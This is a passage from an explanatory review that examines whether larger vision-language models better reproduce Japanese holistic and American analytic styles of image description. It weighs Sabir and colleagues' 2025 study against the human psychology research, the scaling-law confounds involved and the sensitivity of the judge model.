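# Does model size predict how well AI systems reproduce culture-specific ways of describing and reasoning?

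## Cultural styles of description and what model size means

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption for a photograph. Developers train these models on very large collections of pictures and writing, much of it in English, and researchers have begun to ask which culture's way of describing the world the captions follow. Psychology experiments since about 2000 have reported that Japanese and American viewers tend to describe the same scene differently.

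Sabir, Azinovič and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the same difference in AI models. An analytic description puts the main object first, while a holistic one puts the scene or background first. One picture in the study shows a motorcycle parked by a beach. The English caption from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, starts with the motorcycle, then describes the sand, palm trees and sky in the background. The Japanese caption starts with the beach, sand and palm trees, then mentions the motorcycle.

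In Sabir and colleagues' comparison, larger models tended to reproduce these culturally influenced styles better than smaller ones. They suggest that greater capacity (how much a model can store and represent) helps a model generalise across cultural patterns of reasoning. If they are right, some of current models' bias toward one culture's habits should fade as developers build larger models. If the difference instead comes from the training data or the language of the caption, a larger model with the same training would not help much, and a small model with different training might do as well. Their claim also assumes that there are stable differences between groups of people, and psychologists disagree about how stable those differences are.

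### The experiments with people

The theory behind the terms holistic and analytic comes from the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his collaborators. In *Culture and systems of thought* (2001), Nisbett, Peng and colleagues described East Asians as holistic thinkers, who attend to the whole field, look for causes in it and make relatively little use of categories and formal logic. They described Westerners as analytic thinkers, who attend mainly to an object and its category and use rules to explain its behaviour. They speculated that these ways of thinking grew out of very different social systems. The order in which someone mentions the things in a picture is only one small consequence of the theory.

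The best-known test of that consequence is *Attending holistically versus analytically* (2001), in which Takahiko Masuda and Nisbett showed Japanese and American college students animated scenes of fish underwater and asked what they had seen. The Americans tended to start with the largest, brightest and fastest-moving things, such as a trout swimming off to the left. The Japanese students were much more likely to start with the setting, such as a stream, green water or rocks on the bottom. They also reported over 60 percent more details about the context. A textbook chapter, *Culture and Vision*, adds that they were twice as likely to mention relationships and actions, such as a frog climbing on weeds.

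The same study tested memory by showing the students single objects after eight scenes and asking whether they had seen each one before. Half the objects were new, and some appeared against their original background while others appeared against a different one. An unfamiliar background made the Japanese students less accurate but did not affect the Americans, as if the Japanese students had remembered the objects together with their surroundings.

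People from different cultures might see the same things and merely describe them in the order their culture or language prefers. Masuda and Nisbett (2006), in *Culture and Change Blindness*, tried to address this possibility with a task in which viewers often miss quite large alterations to a picture. In their first experiment, two versions of an industrial scene alternated, each on screen for 560 milliseconds with an 80-millisecond blank in between, until the viewer pressed a key to signal the difference. Thirty American and 36 East Asian students, all at the University of Michigan, viewed 30 such pairs. The Americans spotted changes to a main object (a bicycle wheel disappears) faster than changes to the background (a sidewalk moves), as earlier research would predict. The East Asian students spotted both kinds equally fast, and were faster than the Americans on background changes. The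 key statistical result, the interaction between culture and type of change, was right at the usual threshold of significance (p = .05).

Two further experiments showed animated clips to students in Michigan and at Kyoto University and counted how many changes each person could list. In both, the Japanese students listed more background changes than the Americans. The Americans listed more changes to the main objects, though this was clear only in the later, larger experiment. The earlier one had only 19 Americans and 18 Japanese. The later one had 28 Americans and 32 Japanese and gave a much stronger result.

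That larger experiment also varied the scenery. Some clips showed American towns and farms, with a few distinct objects against a plain backdrop. Others showed Japanese towns and farms, full of things that were hard to tell from their surroundings. Both groups found more background changes in the Japanese scenes and more object changes in the American scenes. Masuda and Nisbett cite a companion study in which Americans and Japanese who were first shown photographs of Japanese towns noticed more background changes in a later task than those first shown photographs of American towns. Because the scenery affects what both groups notice, a comparison of descriptions by people or by models needs to use the same pictures throughout.

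Masuda and Nisbett concede that verbal answers can never fully rule out differences in language or conversational conventions. They rely on reaction times from the flicker experiment and on eye tracking for evidence that attention itself differs. In a 2005 study by Chua, Boland and Nisbett, Americans looked at the central object sooner and for longer, while Chinese participants made more eye movements to the background.

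### Replications, and what narration adds

These samples are small, and later attempts to repeat the findings have had mixed success. Hakim, Simons and colleagues (2017), in *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?*, reran three visual tasks, including change detection, with a substantially larger sample than the original studies and a preregistered plan, which keeps researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the data. They found relatively little evidence of robust differences. Chinese and American students differed on some measures of change detection, but not consistently. The Asian participants were living in the United States and may have picked up American habits, but this does little to explain the weaker results, because the East Asian students in the 2006 flicker experiment were living there too.

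Replications comparing the US and China also found only some of the expected differences. *Investigating cross-cultural differences in reasoning, vision, and social cognition through replication* found few of them among university students. *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks*, a broader study by Cao, Carstensen and colleagues, included change detection and the description of pictures from memory. Only 5 of the 12 tasks showed a robust difference in the predicted direction. Picture description replicated comparatively well. American and Chinese adults differed on it much as the fish study would suggest, according to Carstensen, Cao and colleagues (2024) in *Cognitive diversity in context*.

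Carstensen and colleagues then gave the description task to children between 3 and 12, with 108 in the US and 117 in China after exclusions. Each child looked at seven pictures for 15 seconds each and said what was in them. The American children mentioned the main object first 86 percent of the time and the Chinese children 81 percent. The difference is statistically significant (p = .04) and in the expected direction, but it is small, and children in both countries usually began with the object. Senzaki, Masuda and colleagues (2016), in *The Communication of Culturally Dominant Modes of Attention from Parents to Children*, used a harder version of the task, in which Canadian and Japanese children had to remember and describe animated scenes. They found no cultural difference at any age when the children worked alone, which they attributed partly to the difficulty of the task.

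Individuals also may not have a consistently holistic or analytic style. Carstensen and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Na and others, who took ten measures of analytic and holistic thinking and ten of social orientation and found little evidence that consistent individual differences underlie the group averages. Someone who describes a picture's background first may not explain a crime by its circumstances. Likewise, a Japanese-looking caption from a model is not evidence that the model reasons in a Japanese-looking way.

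An experiment that predates most of these replications helps explain the pattern. Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii (2014), in *When Is Perception Top-Down and When Is It Not?*, tracked the eye movements of students at the University of Alberta and Kobe University as they watched underwater clips of about 25 seconds. The researchers had made the fish brighter and faster than in the 2001 cartoons. One set of students, 35 Canadians of European descent and 34 Japanese, only watched the clips. Their gaze did not differ by culture, and both groups looked mostly at the fish. A different set, 31 Canadians and 35 Japanese, were told beforehand that they would have to describe the video in detail for a minute after it ended. In this set, the Japanese students spent more time looking at the background, and less time looking at the fish, than the Canadians did.

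Their descriptions differed in the same way. The researchers scored the first sentence about each of eight clips. On average, Canadians mentioned a main fish in 4.93 of the eight sentences and Japanese students in 3.09. Canadians mentioned the background in 2.74 and Japanese students in 4.57. A sentence that mentioned both earned a point for each, so word order within the sentence did not affect the scores. Across all participants in the narration experiment, people who looked more at the background also talked more about it (r = .61).

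Senzaki and colleagues conclude that constructing a narrative brings out the cultural difference, and support this with a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether one variable carries the effect of another. That analysis is weak evidence, because people looked before they described what they saw. The change of instruction is better evidence. When the two experiments were pooled, the cultural gap in gaze depended significantly on whether people expected to describe what they saw (p < .02).

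Other critics doubt that culture explains even the differences in description. Tajima and Duffield, in *Linguistic versus cultural relativity* (2012), compared English, Chinese and Japanese speakers. The Japanese speakers mentioned more background details than either of the other groups and remembered them more accurately. If a shared East Asian outlook were the cause, the Chinese speakers should have resembled the Japanese speakers. They did not, so Tajima and Duffield attribute the difference to grammar. The small gap between American and Chinese children suggests that grammar may not be the whole explanation. Both results would fit if culture makes a modest difference and the structure of Japanese enlarges it, but neither study shows this. A commentary on the website Cognition and Culture makes a more basic objection, that a society requiring people to attend to their relationships gives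 them no obvious reason to attend to the background of a visual scene.

The least reliable part of this literature matters least for vision-language models, because captioning is a form of narration and the cultural difference appears most often in people's narrations. In the human studies, the Canadian and Japanese students differed by about 23 percentage points in how often they mentioned the background first, while the American and Chinese children differed by five points in how often they mentioned the main object first. These are tendencies, and the groups overlap a lot.

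### Captions in seven languages

Computer scientists can collect far more descriptions than psychologists can by generating most of them by machine. Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural and Linguistic Diversity Improves Visual Representations*, compared captions in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Vertex, a commercial Google service, generated 75,600 captions for 3,600 geographically varied photographs, and LLaVA, an early vision-language model, generated another 64,800 in six of the languages. The researchers used GPT-4 to translate everything into English, then turned each caption into a scene graph, a list of the objects it mentions, their attributes and the relations between them. For example, "An old man on a grey bench" contains two objects (man, bench), two attributes (old, grey) and one relation (on).

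Three English captions from Vertex for the same photograph together named 3.65 objects on average, while a set of one English, one French and one Chinese caption named 4.31. Averaged more widely, sets that mixed languages beat single-language sets by 21.8 percent on objects, 24.5 percent on relations and 27.1 percent on attributes. This suggests that speakers of different languages differ in what they consider worth mentioning.

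In the same data, combining English captions from three different models also raised the number of objects, to 4.63, so the increase does not come only from mixing languages. Ye and colleagues did find, however, that the objects added by other models differ from those added by other languages. Three Japanese captions from Vertex contained fewer relations than three English ones (2.37 against 2.96), although Nisbett's theory predicts more. They also contained fewer objects, so the service may have written barer captions in Japanese. The study shows that content varies by language, but not that Japanese captions have a holistic style.

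Ye and colleagues' human evidence for that narrower point comes from ten English speakers in the United States and ten Japanese speakers in Japan, who captioned 30 images. After reading the captions, the researchers judged that the Japanese ones mentioned background objects and information more often. This finding agrees with the psychology research, but it rests on the researchers' reading of a few hundred sentences.

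Their last experiment bears most directly on model size because it held size constant. They fine-tuned eight versions of GIT, a fairly simple captioning model, by training it further on a small, specific dataset. All eight versions learned from the same 1,800 images, but seven got captions from a single language each, translated into English, and one got an even mixture. The researchers then measured how closely the content of each version's captions for new images matched that of captions from each language, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every single-language version did best on its own language. The version trained on Japanese-derived captions scored 0.266 on Japanese and 0.212 on English, while the one trained on English captions scored 0.271 on English and 0.229 on Japanese. The pattern recurred when the training captions came from people instead of Vertex.

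All eight versions had the same number of parameters and wrote in English, so the difference must come from the content of the training captions. Phrasing left over from translation could explain part of it, but a classifier correctly identified the original language of the translated text only 16 percent of the time, close to chance for seven languages. The gaps are modest, but they show that a model can learn the descriptive content of one language's captions without getting larger.

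### Three meanings of cultural fidelity

All of this concerns how people describe things, but much of the research on AI and culture concerns something else. The term "cultural fidelity" covers both. It generally means how closely a model's output matches what people of a given culture produce, know or answer, and each of these requires a different test.

Researchers measure fidelity in style by comparing a model's descriptions with those a group of people produce. They might compare how often the model and the people begin with the background.

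Fidelity in knowledge means getting facts about a culture right. Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn from Cultural Theory*, give an example from the CVQA benchmark, in which a photograph of a rice cake comes with questions about its name and when people usually sell it in the Philippines. They looked at 35 recent papers on images and culture and complain that such datasets often reduce culture to naming or recognising things in broad categories such as food and clothing. The datasets rarely cover whether an object is for domestic or ritual use, who prepares it, or what it symbolises.

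Fidelity in values is agreement with what a population believes. Researchers usually measure it by asking a model survey questions on topics such as family, religion or authority and comparing its answers with those of people in a given country.

Success on one of these does not guarantee success on another. A model might name every dish on a Filipino table but still describe the table in the order an American would. Another might open its Japanese captions with the background, because the Japanese captions in its training data do, but misidentify the festival in the picture. There is also little reason to expect size to affect all three alike, because thousands of separate facts about food and festivals take up much more of a model's capacity than a single habit of ordering.

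The tests also differ in what counts as a good score. On a factual test, with questions such as the one about a rice cake, more right answers are better, but a test of style or values measures how closely a model matches the spread of human responses, and the model can miss in either direction. The Japanese students in the narration experiment mentioned the background in their first sentence for a little over half of the clips, so a model that did so every time would be too holistic to match them. A larger model that writes more holistic Japanese captions than a smaller one is therefore closer to Japanese speakers only if the smaller model was less holistic than they are and the larger one has not overshot them.

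### Parameters, data and compute

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the long series of multiplications and additions that turns its input into output. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's prediction (of the next word in a caption, for example) with the actual word, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The B in a name like Gemma-3-12B stands for billions of parameters. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any given word, so they have a total parameter count and a smaller active count. A claim about their size should specify which count it uses.

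A model depends on its training data as well as its parameters, and both the quantity and the mixture of that data matter. Researchers here use "training exposure" to mean how much text or imagery from a particular language or culture the data contained. Developers measure quantity in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Compute is the total arithmetic that training takes, and a common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per parameter per token. A model with twice the parameters and the same data therefore needs about twice the compute.

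Error tends to fall in a regular way as any of these resources grows, provided the others do not run short. The usual description is a power law:

error = αx^(-c) + ε

Here x is the amount of the resource, α sets the overall scale, c determines how quickly the error falls, and ε is the error that remains however large x gets, for instance because several next words would be equally acceptable. Suppose x is the number of parameters in billions, α is 0.4, c is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. A model with 1 billion parameters then has an error of 0.5. With 4 billion the error is 0.3, with 16 billion 0.2, and with 64 billion 0.15. Each fourfold increase halves the removable part of the error, so the first increase lowers the error by 0.2 and the third by only 0.05.

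For real language models, c is usually well below 0.5, which makes the curve flatter. If c were 0.1, going from 12 to 27 billion parameters would remove about 8 percent of the removable error. A difference that small could easily go undetected in a test with a thousand pictures and rough scoring.

The error in these laws is also an average over all the test data. If Japanese captions are a small share of that data, the average error can fall steadily while the error on Japanese captions hardly changes, or the other way round. The variable x can also be something other than the number of parameters, such as the amount of training data. Adding Japanese captions to the training data can lower the error on Japanese captions at a fixed model size, much as it did for the versions of GIT.

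### Comparing models of different sizes

Researchers who want to study the effect of size usually compare existing models by parameter count, but models from different developers differ in nearly everything. Sabir and colleagues, for example, compared GPT-4o with VILA-JP-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model built for Japanese. It is safe to infer that GPT-4o is larger, although OpenAI has not published its parameter count. GPT-4o also had different training data (probably far more of it), a different component for processing images, and different tuning after the main training. Any of these differences could make its Japanese captions more holistic, so each is a confound, a factor that varies along with size and could explain the result instead. A cross-family comparison like this one can show that one product does better than another, but it provides little evidence of why.

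A within-family comparison uses models of different sizes from a single developer's series, with similar data and training. Sabir and colleagues include one such pair, Google's Gemma-3 models with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. If those two described pictures differently, size would be a much more plausible cause, because most other explanations would be ruled out. However, they compare the pair only on English captions. For Japanese, they use only the 27-billion-parameter model and compare it with models from other series.

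Even a comparison within one model family doesn't isolate the effect of size. Google trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 14 trillion tokens and the 12-billion one on 12 trillion, according to its technical report. By the rule of thumb above, the larger model received about 2.6 times the compute with 2.25 times the parameters, so any advantage it has could come partly from the additional text. Training also starts from random values, so two runs of the same design would produce slightly different models, and developers rarely release both. Two sizes are also too few to fit a curve, so a difference between them might be a trend or noise.

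To isolate the effect of size, researchers have to train models that differ only in their number of parameters, using the same data in the same order and the same procedure, with several runs at each size. A separate set of runs would keep the number of parameters fixed and vary the share of Japanese, or of any other language, in the training data. Such runs are expensive, so researchers mostly do them with models far smaller than GPT-4o.

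## The comparison of small and large models on Japanese and English image descriptions

Sabir and colleagues had each model describe the same photographs and compared how many of each model's descriptions opened with the background. They base their claim about size on three models and one set of photographs, but their tables contain many more relevant results.

### Pictures, models and judge

Most of the photographs came from COCO, a standard collection of about 120,000 everyday scenes, each with five English captions written by people. The researchers drew 7,000 pictures at random from one part of it and ran four object-detection programs on each to label what it showed, such as "cat" or "bird". They then scored how similar the labels were for each of the six pairs of programs, and kept the roughly 5,000 pictures for which at least three of the six scores exceeded 0.8.

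This filter ensures that each picture has a recognisable object, but it probably also favours pictures that anyone would describe by starting with the object. To check this, the researchers drew another 1,000 unfiltered COCO pictures at random. All three models that wrote in Japanese opened with the background more often on the unfiltered pictures, by about seven percentage points. The study also used 1,000 photographs taken in Japan and two much smaller sets of Japanese pictures from existing tests of Japanese vision-language models.

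GPT-4o and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 wrote in both Japanese and English. VILA-JP-14B, from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, wrote only in Japanese. GPT-4o's predecessor GPT-4V, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the 11-billion-parameter LLaVA-CoT wrote only in English.

GPT-4o then served as the judge model, a language model that scores or classifies model outputs. It labelled each caption holistic or analytic, guided by labelled examples in its prompt. One version of the prompt had five examples chosen at random, and another had six, three of each kind. A model's holistic rate is the percentage of its captions that the judge labels holistic. GPT-4o labelled its own captions as well as those of the other models, and the choice between random and balanced examples sometimes changes which model ranks higher.

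### Three models in order of size

Sabir and colleagues support their claim with the result from the 1,000 random pictures, using balanced examples for the judge. In Japanese, the holistic rate was 24.0 percent for VILA-JP-14B, 28.8 percent for Gemma-3-27B and 35.5 percent for GPT-4o. The rates rise with size if GPT-4o is the largest of the three, which seems safe to assume.

Sabir and colleagues offer two possible reasons why greater capacity would help: richer internal representations and more training exposure. But training exposure is not a property of size, so if it explains the ordering of the models, parameter count may be irrelevant. In an appendix, they rank three influences on a caption's style: the language of the output, which they call the most consistent, then model size, then the choice of pictures.

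The gaps are too big to blame on which 1,000 pictures happened to be in the sample. For a rate p measured on n pictures, the standard error, or typical sampling error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 1.35 points for VILA-JP and 1.43 for Gemma. The standard error of the difference between them is the square root of 1.35² + 1.43², or 1.97 points. The actual difference is 4.8 points, about 2.4 times as large. Between Gemma and GPT-4o the difference is 6.7 points, about 3.2 times its standard error. Sampling alone would produce gaps this big about 1.5 percent of the time in the first case and 0.1 percent in the second. The true margins are probably a little tighter, because all three models described the same pictures.

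However, evidence about the effect of model size depends on how many models are compared, and this comparison has only three. Even if size had no effect on style, three models would rank from smallest to largest by chance one time in six. Testing the same models on more pictures would not lower that probability.

This comparison is also across model families, so it has the usual confounds, and VILA-JP is an especially awkward choice for the small end of the scale. *Constructing Multimodal Datasets from Scratch for Rapid Development of a Japanese Visual Language Model* (Sasagawa, Maeda and colleagues, 2024) reports that VILA-JP combines a 13-billion-parameter Japanese language model with a 428-million-parameter image encoder. Its main training stage used 12 million pictures with Japanese text and another 12 million with English text. Sabir and colleagues therefore treat VILA-JP as a Japanese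 model even though it learned to describe pictures from as much English data as Japanese.

Much of the rest of VILA-JP's training data came from OpenAI's models. To teach VILA-JP to follow instructions, Sasagawa and colleagues had these models write 156,000 Japanese samples about COCO images, some of them detailed descriptions. GPT-4o wrote another 12,000 conversations about photographs of Japan by a photographer who uses the name ThePioneer. Sabir and colleagues took their test pictures from the same two collections, so VILA-JP had probably trained on some of them. One would expect this training to pull VILA-JP's style toward that of GPT-4o, the model it is compared with, but their styles still differ. This could mean that a 14-billion-parameter model can't fully pick up the style, or only that most of the samples were question-and-answer exchanges that taught little about how to open a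 description.

### The order on the other pictures

The same three models also captioned the filtered COCO pictures and the Japanese pictures. Sabir and colleagues report these results with both kinds of examples for the judge. The table shows the Japanese holistic rates in percent.

| Pictures | Judge's examples | VILA-JP-14B | Gemma-3-27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random COCO | balanced | 24.0 | 28.8 | 35.5 |
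| 5,000 filtered COCO | balanced | 16.9 | 21.1 | 28.6 |
| 5,000 filtered COCO | random | 13.9 | 13.5 | 23.6 |
| 1,000 photographs of Japan | balanced | 66.0 | 64.6 | 73.4 |
| 1,000 photographs of Japan | random | 55.1 | 65.2 | 63.9 |
| JA-VLM | balanced | 33.3 | 33.3 | 61.9 |
| JA-VLM | random | 28.6 | 28.6 | 38.1 |
| HERON | balanced | 41.9 | 39.5 | 53.5 |
| HERON | random | 30.2 | 27.9 | 34.9 |

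GPT-4o has the highest rate in eight of the nine rows, so its lead is fairly solid, at least with GPT-4o as the judge. Native Japanese speakers who rated a sample found a much smaller gap between it and VILA-JP. The order of VILA-JP and Gemma is unreliable. Rates rise with model size across all three models only in the first two rows, both of which use COCO pictures with balanced examples. With random examples on the filtered COCO pictures, VILA-JP and Gemma are level.

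On the Japanese pictures with balanced examples, VILA-JP matches or slightly exceeds Gemma on all three sets, though Gemma has about twice as many parameters. The differences are too small to show that VILA-JP is more holistic, but Gemma's extra 13 billion parameters gave it no visible advantage on the pictures where one might most expect a Japanese style. VILA-JP may have had some help on the photographs of Japan if it had seen them in training.

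When the judge is given random examples, VILA-JP falls ten points behind Gemma on the same photographs, far more than sampling error would explain, and Gemma moves slightly ahead of GPT-4o. Gemma's rate is nearly the same with both versions of the prompt (64.6 and 65.2 percent), while the rates of VILA-JP and GPT-4o drop by about ten points. Only the judge's examples changed, so the drop reflects how GPT-4o, as the judge, sorts captions. The drop is about as large as the differences that Sabir and colleagues attribute to model size.

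The other two sets are too small to support firm conclusions. JA-VLM has 42 pictures, so each caption accounts for 2.4 percentage points. HERON has 21 pictures according to both Sabir and colleagues and the developers of VILA-JP, but the published percentages fit a total of 43 captions. The study does not explain the discrepancy. Either way, VILA-JP's lead over Gemma on HERON is a single caption.

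These small sets do show that models with similar skill can differ in style. Both sets began as question-answering tests, and Sasagawa and colleagues had already run VILA-JP and GPT-4o on them. On JA-VLM, VILA-JP scored 3.69 out of 5 and GPT-4o scored 3.85. The National Institute of Informatics' *Announcement of LLM-jp-3 VILA 14B* describes the two as comparable despite VILA-JP's smaller size. That is fair for JA-VLM but overstates VILA-JP's performance on HERON, where it scored 57 percent and GPT-4o scored 88. With balanced examples, GPT-4o wrote almost twice as many holistic captions as VILA-JP on the same JA-VLM pictures (62 percent against 33). A better grasp of what is in the pictures therefore does not fully explain why GPT-4o opens with the background more often.

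### The two Gemma models in English

The study compared different sizes of model within only one family, Gemma 3, using the 5,000 filtered pictures with balanced examples. The 12-billion-parameter model's English captions were 13.78 percent holistic, and the 27-billion-parameter model's were 13.54 percent. The gap of 0.24 points is about a third of its standard error. With this many pictures, a real difference of two points would probably have shown up.

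Results on the other image sets were similar. The two models scored 19.3 and 19.2 percent on the random COCO pictures, and 54.8 and 54.9 percent on the photographs of Japan. Giving the judge random examples made little difference, with scores of 14.2 and 14.5 percent on the filtered COCO pictures and 54.1 and 55.3 percent on the Japanese ones. The models differed by more than two points only on the tiny HERON and JA-VLM sets, where neither model was consistently ahead.

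Doubling the parameters therefore made no detectable difference to how often Gemma 3 opens an English caption with the background. One reason for caution is that Google trained both models by distillation, in which a model learns to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, assigns to each possible next word (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Models trained to match similar probabilities may describe images in similar ways whatever their size.

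Sabir and colleagues could also reply that English is the wrong language for detecting an effect of model size. English dominates most training data, so a 12-billion-parameter model may already have learned all there is to learn about how English captions begin. Extra capacity would then matter only for the less common Japanese pattern. This is reasonable, and the missing run of the 12-billion Gemma in Japanese would test it. That run would not have needed much computing power, since the researchers ran their experiments on two graphics processors and the 27-billion model is the more demanding of the two.

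Across model families, the holistic rate of English captions doesn't track size either. On the random pictures, LLaVA-CoT, with 11 billion parameters, had a holistic rate of 23.2 percent, four points above the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. GPT-4V scored 24.3 percent and GPT-4o 26.2 percent.

GPT-4o's high rate in English is a problem for the claim, because a model that reproduces American habits well should mostly start with the object. Sabir and colleagues ran human captions through the same judge to get a rough target for each language. On the filtered COCO pictures, with balanced examples, the judge rated 13.1 percent of the human English captions as holistic. The two Gemma models come within a point of that, while GPT-4o, at 19.8 percent, is further away than any other model in the test. For Japanese, the human captions were 27.5 percent holistic, and GPT-4o is by far the closest at 28.6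 percent, with Gemma at 21.1 and VILA-JP at 16.9. The targets are loose because people wrote single sentences for COCO and the models often wrote several. Still, GPT-4o's high rates in both languages look more like a general tendency to describe backgrounds than a better command of the two styles.

### The shift from English to Japanese

A model's language shift is its holistic rate in Japanese minus its holistic rate in English on the same images. A general tendency to describe backgrounds raises both rates, so the subtraction cancels it out and leaves the change that comes with the language. Sabir and colleagues do not calculate this figure, but their tables contain the numbers needed to do so for GPT-4o and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The comparison excludes VILA-JP, the smallest model, because it produced no English descriptions.

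On the random pictures, which Sabir and colleagues use to support their claim, GPT-4o rises from 26.2 percent in English to 35.5 percent in Japanese, a shift of 9.3 points. Gemma rises from 19.2 to 28.8 percent, a shift of 9.6 points. GPT-4o leads Gemma by 6.7 points in Japanese, but it already leads by 7.0 points in English. On these pictures, the larger model's captions therefore shift no more between languages than the smaller model's do.

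The next table gives the shift, in percentage points, for every set.

| Pictures | Judge's examples | Gemma-3-27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random COCO | balanced | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| 5,000 filtered COCO | balanced | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| 5,000 filtered COCO | random | −1.0 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 photographs of Japan | balanced | 9.7 | 15.8 |
| 1,000 photographs of Japan | random | 9.9 | 4.8 |
| JA-VLM | balanced | 9.5 | 42.9 |
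| JA-VLM | random | 4.8 | 14.3 |
| HERON | balanced | 14.0 | 25.6 |
| HERON | random | 0.0 | 9.3 |

On the filtered COCO pictures with balanced examples, GPT-4o shifts by 8.84 points and Gemma by 7.60, a difference about the size of its standard error. With random examples, GPT-4o shifts by 4.4 points and Gemma doesn't shift, a difference well outside sampling error.

The Japanese pictures give the claim its strongest support. With balanced examples, GPT-4o's shift is larger than Gemma's on all three sets. On the 1,000 photographs, it is 15.8 points compared with 9.7, and the 6-point difference is about twice its standard error. On JA-VLM, GPT-4o's shift of 42.9 points amounts to 18 of 42 captions, compared with 4 for Gemma, which is a striking difference even for so few pictures. Perhaps a larger model has learned when a Japanese style is appropriate and uses it more for a street in Osaka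 than for a baseball game in Ohio.

Two other results make this harder to believe. When the judge is given random examples, the order on the 1,000 photographs reverses, and GPT-4o shifts by 4.8 points while Gemma shifts by 9.9. Sabir and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe the same photographs in Spanish, and 67.6 percent of the captions were holistic, compared with 57.6 percent in English and 73.4 percent in Japanese. If the judge used the balanced examples, as it did for their other Spanish results, switching from English to Spanish produces about 10 of the 15.8 points that switching to Japanese does. Nobody in this literature considers Spanish speakers holistic in the Japanese sense, and on COCO pictures GPT-4o's Spanish captions were no more holistic than its English ones. Something other than Japanese culture therefore seems to be raising the rate on these photographs.

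GPT-4o's shift is larger in seven of the nine rows, so the tables give some support to the claim. But the rows reuse the same pictures and captions. They also compare only two models, and the bigger one would have the larger shift half the time even if size were irrelevant.

### Later studies and newer models

Sabir and colleagues had not revised their paper as of February 2026, and no one seems to have repeated the size comparison since. The models they compared are now old. Google described Gemma 3's successors in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o with newer models. Nothing published shows whether these newer models shift more between English and Japanese than the older ones did.

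The most similar later experiment used Chinese instead of Japanese, and a different measure. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to describe complex scenes in detail in English and Chinese, with 100 descriptions for each combination of model and language. Two other language models counted the objects in each description. The average was 10.90 objects in English and 10.06 in Chinese, although the researchers had expected higher counts in Chinese because East Asian viewers in the psychology experiments mentioned more of the context.

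This doesn't directly contradict the Japanese result. Counting all the objects in a caption ignores their order, and a caption that opens with the beach may mention only two things. But the results suggest that whether a model looks holistic depends on the measure. The two models also differed far more than the two languages did, with ERNIE naming 12.31 objects on average and GPT-4o 8.66. Hu and colleagues were not studying size, and comparing two models from different companies could not have shown much about its effect.

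Researchers have also disputed whether switching language reliably changes a model's style. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE answer questions more analytically in English and more holistically in Chinese. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried to reproduce this finding with eight models and more questions, using 30 to 60 in each of four main experiments. They found no overall effect of language in any of the four. A few models gave significantly different answers in the two languages on particular tasks, but none did so consistently.

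Those scattered effects didn't correspond to model size. Qwen3-30B, which has 30 billion parameters, showed a significant difference between languages in two of the four experiments. Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters in total, did so in one. Sun and Wang could not obtain the original questions, so they wrote their own, and they made the models justify each answer, which may have changed the answers. Their tasks also used text rather than pictures, so a model could show no difference between languages on any of them and still describe the background first in Japanese captions.

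The evidence for the newest models is only indirect. *ROLECUE* (2026), a test from November, checks whether vision-language models can tell who is doing what to whom when a sentence puts the person acted on first, as Japanese, Korean and German allow. A model that assumes the first noun is the actor will misread such a sentence. Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect, and InternVL3.5-38B scored at least 90 percent on these sentences. Aya-Vision-8B could not always tell from the picture alone who was acting. This fits the idea that larger models cope better with the structure of languages other than English, although the models that struggled were older as well as smaller. Understanding an unfamiliar word order is also a different skill from choosing to begin a caption with the background, which the smallest model in Sabir and colleagues' Japanese comparison already did in about a quarter of its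 captions.

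## Whether the descriptions reflect culture, grammar or the scoring method

Sabir and colleagues define a holistic description as one that emphasises the broader scene, but their judge model classifies captions by what they mention first. These criteria usually coincide in English but can differ in Japanese. For example, VILA-JP's caption for a picture of zebras reads, roughly word for word, "dry soil field in, grass eating, zebra herd", and the study lists it as background-first. An English speaker would say "a herd of zebras eating grass in a dry field", which starts with the object but has the same content and is also about the zebras.

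A Japanese caption can therefore count as holistic because of Japanese word order or the way the judge sorts captions, even if the model emphasises the same things as it does in other languages. Sabir and colleagues ran several checks that help distinguish these explanations, but they draw fewer conclusions from the results than they could.

### Translating the human captions

Japanese puts the main word of a phrase at the end, while English mostly puts it near the start. The Japanese for "a cat on a sofa" is *sofa no ue no neko*, literally "sofa's top's cat". Tajima and Duffield argue in *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall* (2010, an early version of *Linguistic versus cultural relativity*) that this grammar virtually guarantees the order Masuda and Nisbett observed in the fish experiment. The main verb comes last in a Japanese sentence, so speakers who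 mention the setting will normally do so before the main event. If so, the order of a description is poor evidence of what the speaker noticed first.

To test the effect of language, Sabir and colleagues used GPT-4o and Google Translate to translate human captions for COCO pictures from English into Japanese and back, and from Japanese into English and back. GPT-4o then labelled each version, with balanced examples in its prompt. The table shows the percentage of captions labelled holistic.

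| Original language | As written | Translated into the other language | Translated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.34 | 27.54 | 15.20 |
| Japanese | 27.48 | 16.26 | 26.58 |

The original Japanese captions have a holistic rate 15.1 points higher than the original English ones. Translating the English captions into Japanese raises their rate by 15.2 points, so translation alone reproduces the entire gap. The translated captions open with the background about as often as captions by Japanese speakers do, even though English speakers chose what to say in them.

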